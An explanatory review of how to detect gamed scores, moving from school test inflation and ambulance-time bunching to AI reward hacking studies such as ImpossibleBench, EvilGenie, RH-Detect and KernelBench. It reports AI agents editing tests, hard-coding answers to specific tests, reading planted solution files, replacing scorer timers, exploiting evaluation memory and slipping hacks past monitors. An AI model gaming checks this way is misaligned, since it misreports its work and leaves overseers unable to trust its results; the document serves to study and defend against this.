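In audit testing, researchers try to detect coaching by comparing the gain on a high-stakes test with the gain on another test of the same subject, on which schools have little reason to inflate scores. The American research institute RAND carried out a series of studies on high-stakes testing in the 1990s. One of them, Koretz and Barron's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, examined how far large gains on Kentucky's test represented real learning.

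The two tests use different scales, so researchers divide each change in the average score by the standard deviation of that test's scores. The gap is then:

gap = (change on state test / its standard deviation) − (change on audit test / its standard deviation)

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, applied this comparison to score gains that admirers had called the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students and has no consequences for them or their schools.

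Between 1994 and 1998, average fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. A student in the middle of the original distribution would move to about the 69th percentile with a gain of 0.49, but only to the 56th with a gain of 0.15.

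Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP, the audit test, rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than the national average, though the gains on the state test were larger. In reading, NAEP showed very little gain beyond the national trend.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-grade students at 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on these tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88) but weakly or not at all with their averages on the state test (−0.07 to 0.21). Yet individual students who did well on the state test also tended to do well on the others. Some schools may have coached for the state test much more than others, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between classmates. But the 20 schools were not a representative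 sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

Gains on two tests can also differ for reasons other than gaming. A state test follows the state's curriculum, so students may make real progress on topics that NAEP barely covers. Students may not try as hard on a test without consequences, although this affects the gain only if their effort changes over time. The mix of students taking each test can also change, for example if schools exclude more students with disabilities or hold more students back a year. In Texas, the mathematics comparison also covered different years on the two tests.

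At least one difference between the tests probably made the state's reported gains smaller rather than larger. Some Texas students were already close to the maximum score on the state test and had little room to improve.

NAEP results are also noisy, because a state's sample for one subject and grade is usually only about 1,750 students. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a study of state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024, estimates that just under half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP trends reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error.

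Averaged over many states, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, excluding the pandemic period. For a single state, the typical error in the NAEP trend is almost as large as that gap, so one two-year comparison can't reliably detect ordinary score inflation. In Texas, the gap in reading for white fourth-grade students was 0.18 standard deviations over four years, nearly twice the later average rate across states, and it was larger for other groups.

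The model that reardon and colleagues use also shows that an unusually large state gain predicts little extra gain on NAEP. For 2015 to 2024, again leaving out the pandemic, a state whose own test scores rose by an extra 0.10 standard deviations would be expected to gain only about 0.02 more than average on NAEP. They don't attribute the difference to any particular cause. Some of it may come from real learning that NAEP does not measure, some from score inflation, and some from errors in linking one year's state test to the next.

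### Bunching just past a target

Gaming may also leave a cluster of results just past a target, even when none of those results is unusually good. Bevan and Hood (2006) found this pattern in English ambulance services. The government's target was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead recorded a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

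An upper limit cannot catch late calls recorded as on time, because a response time just under eight minutes and the service's overall score are both plausible. Suppose a service answers 1,000 urgent calls and reaches 700 of them within eight minutes, including 110 in the eighth minute. It reaches another 100 in the ninth. If staff record 60 of those 100 late calls as just in time, the service reports 76% and meets the target, but its records show 170 calls in the eighth minute and 40 in the ninth. Chance would typically move the split between those two minutes by about seven calls, so a shift of 60 is far too large to be luck.

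To find bunching, an inspector needs the individual times, not just the published percentage, and a reasonable estimate of the distribution without the target. The inspector must also consider innocent explanations, such as staff rounding times to the nearest minute. Crews might also hurry when the deadline is close, and the spike would then reflect a real improvement, though perhaps only for the patients nearest the limit.

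Chicago's probation rule created a similar incentive, since a school benefited when a student moved from just below the national norm in reading to just above it. Jacob and Levitt report that teachers were most likely to cheat for students who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before. A fairly small boost could lift these students above the norm, and it would be much harder to notice than a jump to the top of the class.

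## Experiments with planted loopholes and impossible tasks

Nobody knew for certain which Chicago classes had cheated, so Jacob and Levitt had to estimate how much cheating their method missed. Researchers who study AI systems can plant a loophole in a task or make the task impossible to solve honestly. They then know which results are gamed, so they can count how often a check misses gaming and sometimes how often it flags honest work.

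### Proxy and gold rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind, which measured what happens when developers optimise a language model against a flawed scorer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers replaced human judges with a large reward model, whose score they called the "gold" reward. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, whose scores served as the proxy reward. They then optimised answers for the proxy reward and tracked both scores.

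The experiments used two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to increase the proxy reward. With enough optimisation, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, so that a larger d means harder optimisation. The change in the gold reward roughly follows these curves:

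best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Both coefficients depend on the proxy, and larger proxy models generally allowed higher peaks.

The gold reward works as a guard metric for the proxy. A company could approximate it by asking people to rate a sample of answers at regular intervals. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If the proxy reward kept climbing at its initial rate, it would be 2.5 at that peak, so half of the apparent gain would be false.

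A company that stopped optimising as soon as the two scores diverged would therefore stop too early. It should stop when the guard metric stops rising. With the best of about six answers, the proxy would already be at 1.0 and the gold reward at 0.8, but further optimisation could still increase the real gain by more than half.

The exact location of that point is hard to find because the curve is nearly flat around it. In this example, the gold reward is 1.20 for both the best of 150 answers and the best of 22,000. Human ratings with a standard error of 0.05 could not reliably distinguish either from the peak. But stopping at either would lose only 4% of the possible gain, so even a noisy guard metric can prevent most of the damage.

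A real guard metric would be scarcer and less reliable than the gold reward, which was available in any quantity and correct by definition. Human raters are expensive and inconsistent, and a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses too. The smooth curves also show a gradual decline, whereas heavy-tailed error could cause abrupt failures.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of tasks from the existing benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming contest problems, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software with many files. The ceiling on these impossible tasks is zero, so any pass exceeds it.

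Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the agent must write a function that counts certain integers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "one-off" version of each task, one expected answer is wrong. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the written specification, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

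To check that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the altered tests on the official fix and on the unrepaired code. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that let either version of the code pass, and kept 349 tasks for each type of change. They could not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, which came without official solutions.

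OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

These rates depend as much on the setup as on the models. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so a company that tracked only the ordinary pass rate would not have noticed the change in cheating. Letting agents stop and ask for human help also greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. It cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made agents worse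 at the original tasks.

Since every pass on an impossible task breaks the instructions, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how much cheating a transcript monitor misses. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case the monitor missed, the agent wrote code that matched a faulty test and justified it as preserving compatibility with older versions.

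The experiment is less informative about false positives. Unlike with the impossible tasks, the researchers did not know in advance which passing solutions to the original, solvable tasks were gamed. The monitors flagged some of these solutions, and when the researchers read a sample of the flagged ones, most were real cheating.

A company that knows a monitor's error rates can correct its count of gamed results. If the monitor catches a share c of gamed runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, then:

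share of runs gamed = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of gamed runs, wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and flags 12% of all runs. The formula then gives an estimate that about 17% of runs are gamed. This assumes that everyday gaming is as easy to recognise as gaming on the planted tasks, which may not be true.

Impossible tasks can also serve as a guard metric in an ordinary evaluation. The company with the coding agent could mix five impossible bugs in with its 100 real ones. If the agent cheats on 54% of impossible bugs, independently each time, it has a 98% chance of passing at least one of the five. If it cheats on only 2.9%, the chance is 14%, and the company would need about 100 impossible bugs to raise it to 95%.

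A pass on an impossible task shows that the agent broke its instructions, but does not show that it meant to deceive anyone. As *EvilGenie* points out, correcting a faulty test is often what a good programmer should do, and it counts as cheating here only because the instructions forbid it. An agent that games an impossible task might still solve ordinary tasks honestly, so the cheating rate does not show how much of its score on ordinary tasks comes from cheating.

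### Comparing held-out tests, judges and file checks

Most evaluations use tasks that can be solved honestly, so a pass alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated. *EvilGenie* compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, the test script and most of the test cases, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

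The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 clearly specified problems, they confirmed one hack by Codex, three by Claude Code and one by Gemini CLI. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the instructions, they confirmed four hacks by Codex, three by Claude Code and two by Gemini CLI.

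Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, and three were what the researchers call heuristic solutions, which handle many of the test cases without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts; three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so a company could treat a single failure as weaker evidence of gaming than several.

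The held-out tests also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code because the test cases were too similar. Another of its heuristics computed answers properly for small inputs but always printed zero for large ones. If zero is the right answer for most large inputs in the visible tests, it may well be right for most of those in a random held-out sample too.

The check for edited test files flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI, and none had an inflated score. In five, the agent solved the problem and then deleted the test files, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it changed the test script, but its solution also passed the original one. The same check would have been far more useful in ImpossibleBench, where Claude models cheated on conflicting SWE-bench tasks mostly by modifying tests.

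The third method was to show a language model the problem and the final code and ask whether the solution was a hack. With GPT-5 as the judge, there was one false positive and no known misses on clearly specified problems, and two false positives and two known misses on ambiguous ones. In both misses, the code was written to pass an incorrect test case. The judge could not see the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake.

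*EvilGenie* concludes that judges are highly effective and that held-out tests add little to them. The evidence is thin because the runs used to compare judges included only four confirmed hacks on clearly specified problems. GPT-5 caught all four, but a judge that misses half of all hacks would catch all four about one time in 16. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed all four. The much lower detection rates on SWE-bench suggest that judging a short contest solution is easier than judging changes to a large program.

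### Games that record every exploit

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built detection into the task, so they didn't need a judge. They gave models text-based games, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulated file system containing planted exploits. In single-player games, the exploits were a file with the solution and a bug in the rules that a model could find by reading the game's code. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's private instructions, and another let the model insert text into what the opponent saw. The software recorded every use of an exploit.

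In the main test, 12 models each played 21 games, with five runs per game and three consecutive rounds per run. Models used a planted exploit in 17% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one kind of exploit poorly predicted how often it used the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the solution file in only 1.8% of runs but used the planted bugs in 36%. The 36% figure apparently comes from 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

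Roth and colleagues also reported a hack-free win rate, the share of rounds a model won among those in which it did not hack. As a correction for gaming, this rate can overstate the performance of a model that hacks mainly when the game is hard. Suppose a model would honestly win 90% of 50 easy rounds and 30% of 50 hard ones, or 60% overall. If it hacks in half of the hard rounds and the evaluator drops these, its win rate in the remaining rounds is 70%.

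The experiments suggest that this bias is real. When Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder, for example by allowing two guesses in Wordle instead of six, most models hacked more often. It is safer to correct for the bias by counting hacked rounds as losses, or by replaying them with the exploit removed.

ImpossibleBench found the opposite pattern, with agents cheating more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy. The results probably differ because cheating on a large software project requires some understanding of the code, whereas a file with the answer to a Wordle game is equally easy to read however hard the game is. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of success on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to exploit.

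Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it, while threats and promises of reward made little difference. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive rounds of Wordle, models that had hacked once almost always hacked again. A reviewer who confirms one hack should therefore examine the rest of that run closely.

Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but some bugs were hard to turn into a win, and in some games hacking brought no clear advantage. An upper limit on scores would miss exploits that didn't raise the score.

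Although the recorded actions are certain, they do not establish whether a model meant to cheat. The main benchmark's instructions did not forbid looking through the files, so some models may have opened one out of curiosity. A weak model could also trigger a bug by accidentally making an illegal move. Roth and colleagues argue that much of the behaviour was deliberate, citing the repeated hacks and written reasoning in which models describe their plan as an exploit. The software also records only the exploits that the researchers planted, so a model that exploited another flaw in a game would appear honest.

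### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector that works on one collection of planted hacks may fail on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets to test this. It gave six language models 5,021 examples from six of the datasets and asked them to estimate the probability that each example was a hack.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest, 0.817. GPT-5 Nano also flagged 35% of clean examples, compared with 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

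Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when gaming is rare. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% of the benchmark examples correctly, with a false positive rate of 2.2%. If half of the examples were hacks, it caught about 89% of the hacks. At these rates, if 1% of 1,000 results were gamed, it would flag about nine gamed results and 22 honest ones, so about seven in ten flags would be false positives.

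The detectors did worse on long records of agents using tools over many steps than their overall scores suggest. On the two datasets that contain such records, TRACE and METR's MALT, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the others in the kinds of hacks they contain and in how people labelled them, so length and tool use may not fully explain the drop. But the result fits the lower detection rates on SWE-bench, and a company with a coding agent would have to monitor long records of this kind.

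Quan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks. They trained it on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. The table shows the AUROC on each omitted dataset.

| Dataset left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code (number puzzles with an editable checker) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
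| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski (deceptive shortcuts) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT (agent records) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE (agent records) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks with a flawed scoring rule) | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but most of the gain came from one dataset, and performance on another became much worse. Training also made the detector more confident in some of its mistakes, which matters if a company uses the stated probability to decide which results to review.

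Changing the format hurt performance even more. A detector trained on multiple-choice examples scored 0.999 on other multiple-choice examples but 0.492 on free-form ones, which is no better than guessing. Before training, the same model had scored 0.783 on the free-form examples. A company should therefore plant hacks in its own system and test a detector on the resulting records before relying on a published accuracy figure.

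A detector's accuracy also depends on the material it receives. Removing the written reasoning from the records raised the small model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. None of the experiments tested agents that were trying to evade the detector, so detectors could perform worse against such agents.

### Removing the cause of a suspicious gain

Another way to examine a gain is to change something that should not affect the score and see whether the gain disappears. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) propose this approach in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator might remove the headings and bold type from a writing assistant's answers, or slightly alter the physics in a robot simulation.

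Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment that shows why this could work. An evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft earned a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and treated it as zero. In a simulator that could store larger numbers, this landing would fail, while a legitimate one would earn the same score as before.

The evaluator has to change the results of both the old and new versions, because the change might lower every score a little. If the old and new versions score A and B before the change and A′ and B′ after it, then:

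share of the gain that survives = (B′ − A′) / (B − A)

Suppose a judge rates the old writing assistant 6.0 and the new one 7.5. After the evaluator removes the formatting, the ratings are 5.9 and 6.2. The gain falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, or 20% of the original, so most of it came from formatting.

Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score should measure. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, in which case part of the lost gain was real. Removing them could also make an answer harder to follow, so someone has to check that the meaning is unchanged. The evaluator must also think of the right feature to change, because removing headings won't reduce a gain that came from flattering the reader.

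The published evidence leaves it unclear how well stress tests perform. Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for reinforcement learning, measured on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. This means that 78.4% of the episodes they flagged involved hacking, and that they caught 81.7% of all hacking. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives identical figures for a set of six anomaly detectors.

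One of those six detectors was an acceptance band, which flagged any score more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores, so if the middle half of the coding agent's past scores ran from 38% to 42%, the band would run from 26% to 54%. With normally distributed scores, the band would flag only two or three honest results in a million, but it would miss any modest false gain. Another detector used a guard metric and raised an alarm when the reward and the true objective stopped moving together.

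### High scores with too little reasoning

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a test of how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward. It is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. The researchers planted loopholes, such as answers hidden in the question, so they knew which solutions the test should flag. TRACE succeeded in mathematics, and in programming tasks it detected hacking over 30% better than a 32-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning.

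TRACE is most useful when a model's written explanation is misleading. A model might notice a leaked answer and still write out a plausible derivation, which would pass a monitor that reads only the text. TRACE would provide evidence that the model did not need most of the derivation.

TRACE can also help find loopholes that nobody has identified. If a model starts getting high rewards on one group of questions after very little reasoning, developers can look for something those questions share. They could compare each result with that of the model before training to avoid flagging easy questions, which would have needed little reasoning then too. A newly learned shortcut should produce a sudden drop in reasoning. Real learning can also reduce the reasoning a model needs, so a drop is a reason to investigate but not proof of gaming.

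Cheating can take as much effort as honest work. An agent that cheats on a SWE-bench task may have to read several files and write elaborate code to satisfy contradictory tests. TRACE would not flag a hack that requires as much reasoning as an honest solution, but a judge or a held-out test might.

### What an agent can score without solving anything

Besides checking an agent's results, an evaluator can check the test itself by measuring how high an agent can score without solving any tasks. The simplest version uses an agent that does nothing. *EvilGenie* mentions GenProg, an early program-repair system that had to make a program sort a list. The repaired program returned an empty list and passed, because the scorer checked only that the output was in order. Running a program that always returned an empty list would have exposed the flaw before anyone used the test.

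ImpossibleBench included this kind of check when it ran its altered tests on unrepaired code. The company with the coding agent could do the same with its 100 bugs. If the tests for eight bugs pass without any repair, those tests are faulty, and the company should fix or remove them before it compares any versions.

BenchJack, an audit of agent benchmarks by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looks for ways to exploit their scoring. According to Roth and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers reported in April 2026 that hacking alone could achieve near-perfect accuracy on some of the main benchmarks. Even a perfect score on such a benchmark does not prove that an agent can do the tasks.

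If an audit shows that some tasks pass automatically, the company can remove them and recalculate the score. If it shows an exploit that an agent has to seek out, the company has to close the loophole and rerun the test, or check the records for signs that an agent used it. It cannot simply subtract the exploit's score from everyone's results, because an honest agent may have gained nothing from it.

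An audit like BenchJack shows what score an agent could get by cheating, but it does not show that any published score came from cheating. A failed search for exploits also does not prove that a benchmark is secure, since a more capable agent might find exploits the auditors missed. The company should repeat the audit when it adopts a stronger agent, preferably using that agent to search for exploits.

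## Speed tests with a physical limit

Hardware limits how fast a program can run, so a speed test has a ceiling that anyone can calculate from the hardware's specifications. On most other tests, an evaluator can only estimate the ceiling. In many speed tests, AI systems write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). Training and running AI models takes so much of this arithmetic that faster kernels are valuable.

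### The task and its score

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, introduced a set of 250 such tasks. Each task gives the model a working reference program in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and asks for a faster program that produces the same answers. The tasks range from a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, to a complete neural network. The target metric is the speedup:

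speedup = time of the reference program / time of the new program

A program that takes 2 milliseconds (ms) when the reference takes 6 has a speedup of 3.

Speed counts only if the answers are right, so comparing the outputs of the model's program and the reference program serves as a guard metric. In Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, the version that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains, the model's program has to match the reference on five sets of random inputs. The scorer then averages 100 timed runs. The overall score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's program is correct and runs more than p times as fast as the reference. For example, fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the program is correct and faster than the reference.

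Some summaries of speedup are much easier to distort than others. Suppose nine of ten programs run at the same speed as the reference, and the tenth has a false speedup of 100. The arithmetic mean is 10.9, the geometric mean is 1.6, and fast_1 is 10%.

### The least time a program can take

A GPU has to move data to and from its memory and do arithmetic on it, and each has a maximum rate. Because the GPU can do both at once, the total time is at least the longer of the two, not their sum:

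minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, and often call the minimum time the "speed of light".

*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford lab behind the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab, applies the formula to multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Each entry in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. With 4,096² entries, the total is about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion operations. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms.

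The GPU also has to read two matrices and write a third. Each has about 16.8 million entries of two bytes, for a total of roughly 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, moving them takes about 0.03 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, so the minimum time is 0.138 ms.

| Measured time | Share of peak arithmetic rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 690% | Impossible: too short even to move the data |
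| 0.10 ms | 138% | Impossible: long enough to move the data, too short for the arithmetic |
| 0.14 ms | 99% | Possible in theory, but suspicious |
| 0.20 ms | 69% | Plausible |

A time of 0.14 ms is suspicious because the calculated limit assumes that the GPU never waits and fetches each number from memory only once. Real programs rarely come close to that limit, so the Stanford group advises investigating any result that does.

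The calculated minimum depends on the number format and clock speed that the evaluator assumes. If the evaluator assumes a 32-bit format that the H100 processes at half the speed, the minimum doubles to about 0.28 ms, and a program that takes 0.20 ms with 16-bit arithmetic will look impossible. It is also easy to set the minimum too low. Evaluators often lock a GPU at a reduced clock speed to make timings consistent. At three-quarters of the rated speed, the true minimum for the arithmetic rises to 0.184 ms, and an evaluator who still uses 0.138 ms will accept some impossible results.

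The 137 billion operations also assume the standard way of multiplying matrices. Strassen's 1969 method replaces eight multiplications of half-sized matrices with seven, but requires extra additions. One round of it would cut the arithmetic by nearly an eighth, so in principle a legitimate program could finish slightly below the limit. The physical limit applies only to a given amount of work, so someone has to decide how much work the answer requires.

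### Why a fixed multiple is a poor limit

KernelBench's own code uses a much simpler upper limit that requires no knowledge of the hardware. By default, it flags any program more than 10 times faster than the reference. The developers test their scorer on programs that use known hacks. According to the project notes, these include programs that reuse stored results, alter the inputs or move work to where the timer may miss it. The scorer has to reject each one for wrong answers or flag it for excessive speed.

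A fixed multiple can miss impossible times because a speedup depends on the reference as much as on the new program. Suppose the reference multiplies the two matrices in 0.20 ms. That is already so fast that no program using the standard method could actually achieve a speedup above 1.45. But the test flags only times below 0.02 ms, so a reported time of 0.05 ms, which is physically impossible, passes with a speedup of 4.

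A slow reference causes the opposite mistake, flagging a legitimate speedup. In a diagonal matrix, every entry off the main diagonal is zero, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. Suppose the reference ignores this and does the full multiplication with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second, so this takes at least 2 ms. A program that just rescales the rows only has to read one large matrix and write another, which takes at least 0.04 ms. If both programs ran as fast as the hardware allows, the second would be about 50 times faster without cheating, and the test would still flag it.

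A computed bound can fail in the same way. If the evaluator counts the operations in the reference program, the minimum time comes out at 2 ms and the legitimate shortcut looks impossibly fast. The evaluator has to count only the operations that any correct solution needs.

Speedup is a poor measure of how close a program is to the hardware's limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) compared speedup with closeness to the limit for programs written by AI agents, and found a correlation of only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A program could be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

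### Computed bounds in practice

Lin and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built their benchmark around the physical bound. It has 235 problems from 124 AI models, and a tool called SOLAR works out the minimum time for each on Nvidia's B200 GPU. If T is a program's time, B the time of a baseline program and L the physical limit, its score is:

score = (B − L) / [(T − L) + (B − L)]

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 0.14 ms and a baseline of 0.30 ms, a program that takes 0.20 ms scores 0.73. The agents' median score against the PyTorch reference was also 0.73, and few programs came close to 1.

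A program that beats the limit would score more than 1, and Lin and colleagues treat such a score as a reason to audit both the program and the bound. Checking the bound is sensible because SOLAR considers only the size and shape of the data, so it can miss a legitimate shortcut that depends on the values, such as one that exploits a long run of repeated numbers.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. In 259 of these, the agent had used less precise arithmetic than the problem required. In another 134, it had replaced parts of the scorer's code, such as the timer, and in 100 it had moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not cover. Lin and colleagues identified these submissions by checking the running program and having a language model read the code, so the counts do not show how much gaming the physical bound would catch.

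*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that question. The group, also at Nvidia, developed µCUTLASS, a compact language that lets agents describe a kernel without writing all the low-level code. They tested three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench problems, with up to 40 attempts per problem in each setup. They flagged any program whose runtime was more than 10% below the physical limit, a margin that allowed for some measurement error. Because their rules allowed 16-bit arithmetic, they calculated the limit using the faster 16-bit rate.

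This flag seldom fired because most gamed programs were not fast enough to beat the limit. Most exclusions came from a language model that reviewed the code and from a check for programs that only called existing library functions. Together, the three checks excluded between 7 and 314 attempts per setup, out of a possible 2,360. These counts are uncertain because another table in the paper lists 345 library-only attempts for one setup, which is more than the 314 maximum.

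The exclusions lowered GPT-5.2's average speedup in one setup from 5.34 to 2.85 (both geometric means). The physical limit for the 59 problems averaged 7.46 times the speed of PyTorch, so even the inflated average was physically possible. That average limit also suggests that a flag at 10 is too high for many problems, though it may be too low for others.

The table applies the three limits to four invented results. The reference takes 0.20 ms for the full multiplication and 2.1 ms for the diagonal one.

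| Program | Flag above 10 times | Computed bound | Computed bound with 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication, claims 0.05 ms | passes | review | review |
| Full multiplication, claims 0.13 ms | passes | review | passes |
| Skips a fifth of the multiplication, takes 0.16 ms | passes | passes | passes |
| Honest shortcut for a diagonal matrix, takes 0.05 ms | review | passes | passes |

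The last row assumes that the evaluator has noticed the shortcut and calculated the bound accordingly.

### Sakana AI's CUDA engineer

The best-known false speedups came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., February 2025) describes a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, then test them and repeatedly improve the fastest ones. The system at least matched PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those 186. For a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, the paper reports speedups of 50 times or more. The company advertised gains of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

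Outsiders found the problem within about a day. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the fault to a subtle error in the code. In a statement reproduced on the web page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanks readers such as the X user main_horse for testing the kernels. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

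Scaling Intelligence Lab describes an exploit that can cause this. The scorer runs the reference program first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The new program then does nothing. If the scorer reads the new program's output from the same part of memory, it gets the reference program's answer and marks it correct.

Sakana apologised, repaired its scorer and promised to revise the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* quotes Ha's preliminary estimate that the true improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1x to 2x. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x, and introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

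Hari and colleagues later checked Sakana's published archive with a language model reviewer. For each of 57 problems, they started with the fastest kernel that Sakana had recorded as correct and worked down until the reviewer accepted one. It accepted 52 of the 450 kernels examined. Those 52 had an average speedup of 1.13 by Sakana's own timings, which is near the bottom of Ha's range. The reviewer may have rejected some legitimate kernels, and it also excluded those that only called library functions.

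Flagging speedups of 10 times or more would have sent Sakana's most extreme results to review before publication. But rejecting them automatically would have been a mistake, because a 50-fold speedup on a diagonal matrix can be legitimate. The median speedup of 1.52 times would not have triggered any limit.

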